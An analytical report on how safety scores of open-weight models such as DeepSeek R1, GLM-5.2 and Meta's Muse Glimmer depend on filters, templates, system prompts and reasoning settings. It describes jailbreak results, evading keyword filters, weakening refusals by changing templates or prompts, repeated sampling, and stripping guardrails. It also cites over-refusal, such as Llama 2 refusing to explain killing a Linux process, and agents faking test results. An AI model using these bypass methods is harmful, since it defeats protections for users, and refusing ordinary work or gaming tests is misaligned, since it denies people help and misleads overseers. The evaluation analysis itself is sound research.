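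DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score of 35 to questions about intellectual property. Its example is a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 failed to refuse. So the score also doesn't mean that 65% of the answers were dangerous. Someone worried about weapons would want a score that excludes the intellectual property questions, and DeepSeek does not give one.

The scores in the "chain of thought hidden" row appear to cover only the final answer. Hiding the reasoning raises the raw weights' score from 35 to 58, so in many cases the final answer was acceptable but the reasoning before it was not. The cloud company Ubicloud found the same pattern in newer open-weight models, which refused in their visible answers but included the disallowed content in their reasoning. Anyone who runs R1's weights can read its reasoning, so 35 is the more relevant score for misuse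 of a downloaded copy.

### The in-house test

DeepSeek reports a pair of figures for each category in its own test set. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the answers into three classes. An *unsafe* answer breaks the safety standards, a *safe* one engages with the question and warns the user about the risks, and a *rejection* is a bare refusal from either the model or the filter. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones on more than 95% of a sample.

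| R1 on DeepSeek's questions | Unsafe, raw weights | Unsafe, hosted service | Rejected, raw weights | Rejected, hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 19.7% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| Illegal behaviour | 28.9% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 39.1% |
| Harmful behaviour | 32.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 29.0% |
| Ethical issues | 16.9% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Overall | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |

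The filter removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe answers. It reduced V3's overall unsafe rate by a similar proportion, from 17.6% to 5.3%.

The filter also blocked some answers that would have counted as safe. R1's unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points while rejections rose by 21.7, so these made up about 5 points of the rise, or roughly one in 14 of the raw model's safe answers. The questions were all risky, so this isn't a false refusal rate in the usual sense. The appendix has no paired figures for harmless questions.

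DeepSeek concludes from this test that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. The description fits the hosted service but not the raw weights, which are what people get when they download R1. The hosted service had an unsafe rate of 6.6% in that category, while the raw weights had a rate of 28.9%, the highest of the six models DeepSeek compared.

DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 85.9% on the service and 74.2% as raw weights, which DeepSeek calls a moderate level of safety. A safe answer earns five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none, so a program that rejected every question would score 80%, higher than the raw weights of either R1 or V3.

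### The jailbreak test

For the last test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak instructions and combined them at random with the in-house questions.

| Configuration | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, raw weights | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, hosted service | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3, raw weights | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
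| V3, hosted service | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

With jailbreaks, R1's weights have the second-lowest unsafe rate in the table when DeepSeek's filter is running and by far the highest without it. The unfiltered rate is 20 times the filtered rate. On the hosted service, adding a jailbreak made an unsafe answer less likely.

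The filter blocked 95% of R1's violations under jailbreaks but only 66% on plain questions. Because it blocks only after a keyword match, at least 95% of the violating jailbreak prompts must have matched a keyword. Jailbreak instructions are often long, so they may contain more of the listed words. The resulting answers may also be more blatant and easier for V3 to recognise. DeepSeek doesn't test either explanation. The 95% was measured on 2,232 ready-made instructions, and the filter would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about the keyword list and could try to avoid its terms.

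### Which comparisons with other companies' models are fair

DeepSeek states that its results for other companies' models combine the model's own safety with the effect of any external filters the company runs. It had little choice with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, because it could not download their weights. The table therefore compares raw R1 alone with Claude plus any filters on it.

R1 on DeepSeek's service can fairly be compared with Claude, o1 and GPT-4o, since all four are complete systems. On plain questions, the unsafe rates of R1 (8.5%), o1 (9.0%) and Claude (10.7%) are close. Claude looks best overall because it rejected only 3.6% of the questions, against 27.3% for R1 and 50.4% for o1. The questions and standards are DeepSeek's own, which probably helps its filter, just as Meta's private benchmarks may have favoured Llama Guard.

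The raw weights of R1 and V3 can also be compared. Both models started from the same base model, so the gap between them under jailbreaks (85.9% for R1, 36.4% for V3) must come from later training. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts and responses, but used preference rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, which may have been too little. A model trained to reason at length may also follow elaborate instructions more readily, including harmful ones.

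Comparing raw R1 with hosted GPT-4o is not a fair test of whose weights are safer. R1's unsafe rate on plain questions was 25.2% and GPT-4o's was 22.0%, but OpenAI may have been running filters. Because a filter only removes answers, GPT-4o's rate without filters could be higher but not lower. V3's raw weights had an unsafe rate of 17.6%, so they are safer than GPT-4o's weights on these questions. By the same reasoning, the HELM results retrieved by the Future of Life Institute favour R1 over xAI's Grok-4 on HarmBench, by 0.47 to 0.40, whatever filters xAI was running.

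It is unclear whether DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5 with filters. DeepSeek's general statement implies that it did, because Qwen2.5 is another company's model. But elsewhere DeepSeek groups Qwen2.5, which is open-weight, with its own models and writes that open models have worse jailbreak problems because local copies have no risk control system. If DeepSeek ran Qwen2.5 without filters, the result undermines that explanation, because the model's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 29.7%, slightly lower than GPT-4o's and not far from Claude's. A missing filter would then explain only part of R1's 85.9% rate, and weak refusal training would explain the rest.

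Other developers could remove much of this guesswork by also publishing results from both before and after safety measures, as the nonprofit FAR.AI recommends in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. Its researchers measured models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry separately from their willingness to help. OpenAI's o1 had some of the highest knowledge scores but complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. The researchers judged it safe for controlled use through an API provided its weights stay secure, a condition that an open-weight release cannot meet.

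### Protection that stays on the server

DeepSeek recommends that developers who deploy R1 in a service build a similar risk control system, and suggests that they adapt the safety standards to their needs. This is easier to do because DeepSeek has published the whole review prompt and V3's weights, but the appendix describes the keyword list without printing it.

A deployer can download the same Llama Guard that Meta tested, and a researcher can repeat a version of the test. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do either with its risk control system. A deployer who writes a new keyword list gets a filter with a new value of *k*, which nobody has measured. The 8.5% and 4.3% unsafe rates are evidence that this kind of filter can work well, but they don't describe anything in the download.

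Cost is another obstacle. Llama Guard 3 is far smaller than the largest Llama 3, but V3 is about as large as R1, so a small company would need access to a second very large model to check the first. It could use a smaller reviewer, though that would also change *s*. The advice also only helps people who want a filter, and someone who downloads R1 to get around refusals has no reason to build one.

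Server-side protection can also be temporary. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its safety and security controls before releasing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models to find exploits. Two weeks is enough time for security partners to find problems, but a fix carries over to downloaded copies only if Z.ai trains it into the weights.

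### Telling a model's refusal from a service's

When a hosted service refuses a harmful request, a tester often can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange. The form of the reply sometimes helps, because a filter tends to return an error code or a stock sentence, while a model usually refers to the particular request. But a company can make the two kinds of refusal look alike.

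Under jailbreaks, DeepSeek's hosted service rejected 87.3% of requests to R1, while the raw weights rejected 1.9%. The filter was therefore responsible for nearly all of the service's rejections, but a tester who saw only the service might conclude that the model itself was very cautious. OpenAI's o1 had a rejection rate of 79.8%, and DeepSeek presumes that strict filters explain its frequent refusals. That may be right, but DeepSeek would need to test o1 without filters to rule out that the model itself refused.

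If an open model's weights are run on one's own hardware without a filter, every refusal must come from the model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests open-weight models locally without safety classifiers for the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, and it distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

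The index combines five evaluations, one of which uses common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical and biological weapons, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. Each model gets harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Its score is a weighted mean of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it complies with the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies developed the risk taxonomy now built into the index. Both have a commercial interest in how such models are judged.

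Artificial Analysis deliberately treats open and proprietary models differently to simulate how a motivated actor could use each one. Such a person can skip the filters on an open model but not on a hosted one. This is a good rule for comparing opportunities for misuse, but it is less suitable for the index's other stated purpose, helping decision-makers choose a model. A bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind a guard will not find its configuration in the ranking. Since a guard usually adds false refusals too, the bank can't be sure whether its score would rise or fall.

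For an open-weight model, the refusal rate in the index measures how often the model itself refuses. A proprietary model's total can also include requests that an API filter blocked before they reached the model. The index counts API and model refusals separately, but how the model would have responded to the blocked requests is unknown. The model's own share of the refusals is therefore a minimum estimate of how much it would refuse without the filter.

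The same caution applies to other safety rankings. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open models did worst. Readers would need to know which systems had filters before treating such a ranking as a measure of the weights alone.

### What no refusals can mean: GLM-5.2

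Separating the model from its filters matters less for Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, does not specify whether SaferAI used Z.ai's public interface or its own copy of the weights. If SaferAI ran the weights itself, the result shows directly that they do not refuse these tasks, but shows nothing about Z.ai's filters. If it used the public interface, neither the model nor any filter in front of it refused, so the same conclusion about the weights holds, provided that Z.ai served the released version without special instructions.

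A refusal by a hosted system doesn't establish that the model would refuse without its filters. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. That is good evidence about the product people can use, but the refusals might have come from Anthropic's filters as well as from the weights. A would-be attacker would face a real difference between the two models, but that difference may overstate how differently they were trained.

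For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers with the developer's recommended system prompt and no added filters. It used an 8-bit copy, which seems to be the version Z.ai serves. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on 10 tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws.

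So GLM-5.2's weights do contain some refusal training, and SaferAI's result does not mean the model complies with everything. The wording of the task seems to matter most. CAISI's 30 requests had a clearly stated malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks did not and could pass for security research. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The American models had their companies' filters switched on, so the comparison is uneven in the same way as DeepSeek's.

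Ten tasks is also a small sample. If the tasks were independent, zero refusals would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%. SaferAI's result makes a rate that high less plausible, at least for tasks of this kind. In the security company Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a self-hosted copy also did substantial offensive work, solving three tasks that required multi-step exploitation and low-level debugging.

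CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially for safeguards. Unlike R1, GLM-5.2 has no published pair of results with and without its hosted service's filters, because Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own. CAISI's refusal rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how much Z.ai's service blocks.

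## The chat template and system prompt as part of what was tested

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without added filters but with the system prompt Z.ai recommends. That choice may have affected the model's refusal rates, because the text around a user's request can change how the same weights respond. Testers have to choose that text even when they remove every filter.

### Why a text format affects refusals

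When a user asks "What is the capital of France?", the model receives a longer string that includes the question. In Meta's example for Llama 3.1, the string opens with a start marker and the word "system" between two header markers. It then contains the model's knowledge cutoff, the current date, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and an end-of-turn marker. The question follows under a "user" header, with its own end-of-turn marker. The string ends with an "assistant" header, so the most likely continuation is an assistant's reply.

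Refusal training uses conversations in this format. It teaches the model to start its reply with something like "I cannot" when a harmful request comes before that last header. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that much of the learned safety depends on those opening words. When the researchers compared chat-tuned models with their untuned versions on harmful requests, most of the difference was in the first few tokens of the reply. Even untuned models became much less harmful when the researchers supplied a refusal as the start of the reply.

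If safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, the text just before the reply probably matters a lot. Software that omits the header or uses another model's puts the model in a context its refusal training may not have covered.

### Wrong templates in ordinary software

Many home users download copies of models that volunteers have repackaged, and follow the instructions that come with them. The instructions for one copy of Llama 2 Chat marked the speakers with the plain words SYSTEM, USER and ASSISTANT, until the Hugging Face user clayp submitted Meta's format to replace them in *Update the prompt template to match the Meta provided Llama 2 prompt*. Anyone who had followed the earlier instructions was running the raw weights without their template, and probably didn't know it.

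*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) simulated a similar mistake, in which an engineer switches models but keeps the old template. Most of the 7-billion-parameter models tested produced more harmful output with another model's template; Mistral's was the exception. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compared five templates on a small Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on maths problems. Templates with Llama 2's instruction markers were generally safer than plain-text ones. These models are small and about three years old, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a current model.

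The official template can also change after release. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin noticed that an update to Llama 3.1's files had added a default system message containing the cutoff date and the current date. Another user complained that the implicit prefix was causing "massive headaches". Two testers who both report using the official template could therefore be sending the model different text.

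### From Llama 2's safety prompt to Llama 4's

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its sample code added a safety prompt by default. The prompt described a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and told the model to keep harmful, unethical and illegal content out of its answers. After feedback about false refusals, Meta recommended leaving the prompt out by default.

Mistral made its safety prompt optional from the start. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report in *Mistral 7B* that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. They don't report how many it declined without the prompt, so the result can't show how much the prompt helped.

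Mistral 7B scored lower with a system prompt on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's answers out of ten. It scored 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Llama 2's. When asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, Llama 2 13B Chat with its safety prompt refused on the grounds that terminating processes was not "appropriate or ethical". Without system prompts, both Llama 2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B answered correctly.

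Less than two years later, Meta suggested a prompt for Llama 4 that is instead meant to reduce refusals. In it, Meta tells the model never to use phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's unethical to", which is close to the wording of the Linux refusal.

### What a system prompt changes in current models

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B under three system-prompt settings, keeping the weights the same. The paper's own prompt tells the model how to refuse supportively when a message concerns self-harm, drugs, weapons, violence or sexual crimes. The first two results columns below come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look unsafe. The last two come from SORRY-Bench, using 403 harmful requests and 19 kinds of rewording.

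| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 63.0% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| PsychoSafe prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 13.6% | 19.0% |

Compared with no prompt, the PsychoSafe prompt produced 39 more correct refusals on XSTest and 27 more false ones, even though it includes an instruction to treat educational questions as non-sensitive. On the plain SORRY-Bench requests, it did no better than the one-line generic prompt. Compared with the generic prompt, it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 5 points, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed. A deployer who removes such a prompt can expect a somewhat more useful model that also answers more harmful requests.

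*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses signal detection theory to determine whether a system prompt makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more willing to refuse. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

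- Discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). A higher value means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better.
- Criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A lower value means that the model refuses more of everything.

These formulas give a *d′* for the XSTest columns above of 1.34 with no prompt, 1.49 with the generic prompt and 1.50 with the PsychoSafe prompt. The values of *c*, in the same order, are 0.44, 0.41 and −0.04. So the PsychoSafe prompt separated safe from unsafe requests about as well as the generic prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") did, and nearly all of its extra effect was to make the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

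Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern in a wider test of 13 models, ten of them open-weight, with eight families of system prompt. The average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering, and all 13 models showed a difference in the same direction. Effects on *d′* were smaller and less consistent. More explicit instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination.

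For a model with the average *d′* of about 2.37, switching from an "answer" prompt to a "refuse" prompt would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. These changes are modest, but a deployer might write such prompts without thinking of them as safety settings.

The measurements are somewhat rough. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the first round of labelling, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 sampled responses. The analysis also counts clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all responses, as non-refusals.

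A system prompt that doesn't mention safety can also change how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 36 questions about protein design to DeepSeek-R1, five times each. Some concerned ordinary human proteins and others dangerous pathogens or toxins. With no system prompt, R1 refused 15% of the time. With a prompt that called it a "helpful computational biology research assistant" and asked for complete answers, it never refused. A prompt ending "When in doubt, refuse" raised the rate to 31%. For Mistral Large 3, another open-weight model, the rates in the same order were 0%, 0.6% and 36%.

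The biology prompt resembles one that a start-up might write for its own product. A company that adds such a line to R1 could remove refusals that a tester measured with an empty system prompt. People can also deliberately choose the surrounding text to weaken refusals, and a test with one fixed format does not measure that.

### How this differs from a guard model

A template or system prompt changes what the weights generate, and a guard filters those outputs before they reach the user. In the earlier formulas, the system prompt changes *v* and *f*, the model's own violation and false refusal rates. The shares of violations and harmless prompts that the guard blocks are *r* and *q*.

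In the *RefusalBench* test, the two Claude models' refusal rates varied by less than 7 percentage points across the four alternative system prompts, including no prompt, as a filtered system's would. Anthropic's API returned most of the refusals as content-filter responses, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a filter acting before the model. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro, also a hosted model, rose from 0% to 87% when the prompt told it to refuse in doubtful cases.

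Multiplying the separately measured effects of a guard model and a safety prompt would be a mistake, because both may stop the same violations. Suppose the raw weights produce ten violations, of which the guard alone would catch eight and the prompt alone would prevent five. By multiplication, one violation should get through, since the guard should catch 80% of the five left by the prompt. But if the prompt prevents only blatant violations that the guard would have caught anyway, the guard catches three of the remaining five and two get through, as many as with the guard alone. The prompt would still be worth having, because it would halve the violations if the guard were missing.

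### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

A developer can try to make refusals depend less on the prompt. For Llama 2, Meta generated safer answers with a safety prompt in place, then trained the model to give those answers without it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did something similar with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They used a safety prompt during training and removed it for testing, because users of open models may not include one. The model gave unsafe answers less often and kept most of its maths accuracy.

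Barmina and colleagues got less consistent results when they trained Qwen3.5-27B to give supportive refusals. The retrained model answered almost none of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests under any of the three system prompts. But on XSTest without a system prompt, it refused only 17% of unsafe requests, down from 59% before the training. The training data covered five kinds of risk, and the training apparently did not generalize much beyond them. Low sensitivity to the system prompt is therefore poor evidence of safety on its own.

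### Reasoning and sampling settings

Many current models let the user turn written reasoning on or off, or choose how much of it the model does. For gpt-oss, the deployer sets the effort level in the system message. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off at four sizes, using the same weights for both modes at each size, and judged only the final answers.

| Qwen3 parameters | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
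| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning raised the unsafe rate at every size, and the difference was statistically significant at the three smaller ones. Results from other tests are mixed. *SafeRBench* (2025) also found more risk with reasoning on for the smallest Qwen3 model, but less for mid-sized ones and more again for the 235-billion-parameter version. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), turning reasoning on or off changed the rate of explicit non-compliance by at most 1.5 points in four models, two of them Qwen3.

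The effect was large and in the opposite direction for gpt-oss-120b. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests whose purpose the model had to work out from the context. Without added context, the model responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. One plausible reason is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about a safety policy, so shorter reasoning gives it less opportunity to apply the policy. There seems to be no general rule for predicting a model's score in one mode from its score in the other.

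Sampling settings can also affect safety results. *Temperature* controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on models that had received further training. The higher setting increased average harmfulness for the Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

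The number of attempts can matter more than the temperature. If a model gives a forbidden answer to a request 5% of the time, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A test that samples the request once would usually record a refusal.

### What a release evaluation has to state

For another tester to repeat a result on the same weights and test prompts, the developer needs to publish at least these settings:

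- The exact template, with its file revision and any system message that it adds by default.
- The full text of the system prompt, or a statement that there was none. "Default system prompt" is not enough, since defaults change.
- The reasoning mode or effort level, and whether the score covers the reasoning or only the final answer.
- The temperature and any other sampling settings, the maximum response length, and the number of responses per request. If there were several, the developer should say whether one violation counted as a failure or the score was an average.

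The length limit matters most for reasoning models, which can reach it before giving a final answer. Latif and colleagues report how often each model produced an answer, so that readers don't mistake a missing answer for a refusal.

*RefusalBench* comes close to this standard. Weidener and colleagues print their system prompt word for word, explain how they delivered it to each provider, and give the temperature (0.7) and the number of trials (five). Because they used hosted services, they could not control the template that each host applied. A developer testing its own weights can control the template, and could also repeat the test with no system prompt, since Meta's start-up code runs Scout without one.

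## What a test of the guarded system promises about the released weights

A developer could publish every one of those settings and still have tested a configuration that many users don't run. The test still gives a minimum violation rate for the raw weights. A guard can only remove answers, so with the same prompts, template, system prompt and sampling, the raw weights' violation rate is at least as high as the guarded system's.

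That is a weak promise to anyone without the guard. If the guarded system scores 1.4%, the raw rate could be 2%, or it could be 100% behind a guard that blocks 98.6% of violations. The reverse inference is more useful. If the raw weights score 10%, adding any guard leaves the rate at 10% or lower. A test of the raw weights therefore gives every deployer a ceiling on violations, while a test of the guarded system gives one only to deployers with the same guard. (For false refusals it is the other way round, because a guard can only add to them.)

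To get more than this out of a guarded score, a developer needs an argument about how people use the model.

### The case for testing the whole system

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running AI agents on personal computers. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, reproduces the model card in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. In the card, Meta again argues against deploying the model on its own and strongly recommends placing it inside a larger system with guardrails suited to the use. For common uses such as chat, Meta therefore tested Muse Glimmer together with filters on prompts and responses.

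A separate guard model lets each deployer choose what to block. A security team investigating an attack has to discuss malicious code, which a school may want its homework helper to refuse. Strict refusals in the weights would impose one setting on everybody. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes a cyberattack in which the guardrails of closed models stopped them from helping the defenders, who got help from an open model instead. A deployer can also tune the guard hazard by hazard, as the pharmacy did, and replace it when a better one comes out. Meta describes its protections as layers, from filtering the training data to safety training to guardrails in the product. A test of the weights alone would leave out the product guardrails and understate the safety of what most customers use.

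As an argument about a released model, this needs three premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Most people use the model in the setup that the developer recommends.
2. Deployers install the guard.
3. The guard works on their traffic as it did in the test.
4. Therefore, the guarded system's score predicts the harm the model does in use.

### Who follows the recommended setup

Most use of very large models probably passes through companies that have some reason to follow the developer's advice. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a model with 816 billion parameters. Running it at home takes two high-end Mac Studio computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Few people own those, but seven hosting platforms offered the model on the day of its release. However, a host doesn't have to run a filter, as Google's service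 for Llama 4 shows.

Muse Glimmer is small enough for a single consumer graphics card, so more of its users will run it themselves. Some people also deliberately avoid the recommended setup. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing the guardrails from open models has recently become far easier and more popular.

Nobody knows how large these groups are. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute sees private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, as a benefit of open models. That privacy also keeps developers from learning which configurations people run.

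### How many deployers install the guard

There appears to be no public figure for this. Download counts for guard models would not provide one, because a single download might protect a service with a million users or might only be used by a researcher to grade other models' answers, as Llama Guard is at QCRI. A survey of hosting companies and large deployers would be a reasonable start.

Indirect evidence suggests that deployers of Muse Glimmer may not be running the system Meta tested. Meta's list of files for the model includes the full weights, two compressed versions, a vision encoder and a small "drafter" model that speeds up generation, but no guard model. The model card, as Unsloth reproduces it, does not name the filters Meta used in its tests, so deployers could not assemble the tested system themselves. The start-up commands on Unsloth's page run the model alone.

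Memory is a problem too. Meta compressed the smaller version to about 17 gigabytes so that it would fit on a 24-gigabyte card along with its working memory, the vision encoder and the drafter. Llama Guard 4 would need about 6 of the remaining 7 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The smallest Llama Guard 3 would fit easily, but it is weak on code interpreter abuse, which matters when guarding an agent that writes and runs code.

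Deployers who do install a guard may not run it on everything. OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that these guard models can take a lot of time and computing power. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to check with their internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner. Sometimes it runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and steps in afterwards if the check finds something unsafe. This is sensible, but a company that did the same would release some answers unchecked and others before the check had finished. A test in which the guard reads every message before anyone sees the answer would overstate that company's protection.

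### Whether the guard performs as it did in the test

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on three collections of text. On OpenAI's internal collection, a model had to label each text under several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The other two are a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

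| Model | Internal test, all labels correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% is better than it looks, because a case counts as correct only if the model labels every policy correctly. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the mistakes were independent, a model that labelled each policy correctly 93% of the time would get every label right in only about 48% of cases. A deployer has more reason for concern about how the models rank on different data. Both guards beat gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, on OpenAI's two collections but lose to it by a point or two on ToxicChat, which is probably the closest to a real chatbot's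 traffic. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a guard that reasons from a written policy.

These differences are small compared with how much Llama Guard 3's effect varied between Meta's sets of prompts. Meta doesn't seem to rely on this premise either, since it tells Muse Glimmer's deployers to build evaluation datasets for their own use.

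### From the score to harm in use

Suppose the guard does work exactly as it did in the test. The published score still describes only the requests that reach a guard. With *v* (the raw weights' violation rate) and *r* (the share of violations that the guard blocks) as before, let *g* be the share of all harmful requests that go to a deployment with the guard. Then:

- Violation rate across all use = *v*(1 − *gr*)

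With the earlier example of *v* = 10% and *r* = 0.86:

| Harmful requests that meet the guard | Violation rate across all use | Multiple of the guarded system's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.4% | ×1 |
| 90% | 2.3% | ×1.6 |
| 50% | 5.7% | ×4.1 |
| 10% | 9.1% | ×6.5 |

The share of deployments that have a guard, even if somebody measured it, would be the wrong value for *g*, because people with harmful aims may favor the unguarded ones. If nine deployments in ten had a guard, but these people sent half of their requests to the unguarded tenth, *g* would be 50% and the true rate would be four times the published one. The formula also assumes that the unguarded copies refuse as often as the raw weights do. Modified copies refuse less, so they would push the rate higher.

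A violation rate also doesn't measure how much harm occurs, because it counts a page of song lyrics and a page of weapon instructions as one violation each, and because the total number of requests is unknown. The argument supports a prediction about deployers who run the tested setup on similar traffic, but not about the released model in general.

### The guard as an optional download

In November 2024, Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* objected that Meta's much-praised "safety layer" is an optional download that users have to install themselves. The article quotes Meta's researchers, who had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time but expected deployers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments". Transformer calls that expectation wishful thinking.

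A developer could try to require the guard through its licence. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta's new licence for the model rules out military uses and requires a label on products, but none of the terms he lists requires a guard. Such a requirement would also be hard to enforce. Transformer asked Meta how often it enforced the Llama terms, got no reply, and found no public case of enforcement.

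Most deployers are not attackers, and they benefit from a guard whether or not an attacker would install one. But the value of Meta's guarded score as evidence about misuse depends on whether the person who might misuse the model also controls the software. If a pharmacy deploys the model with its guard, a customer can type a question about bombs but can't uninstall the guard. The guard therefore protects the pharmacy and its other customers, and the score is good evidence about what that customer could do. Somebody who downloads the weights to build a bomb can run the model without the guard, so the score is nearly worthless as evidence about that person.

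Both sides tend to leave out people who run a model on their own computer, mean no harm and have no guard. Whitehead reports that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, told TechCrunch in December 2026 that people who host a model themselves "want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". If a teenager using the family's copy writes about suicide, or an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, there is no separate safeguard to intervene.

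Kolter's point is a reason to test the unmodified weights in their normal format, including in tests without an attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes one test without an attacker, which measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A guard that labels harmful text would probably not detect an agent faking a test result.

### Removability and government review

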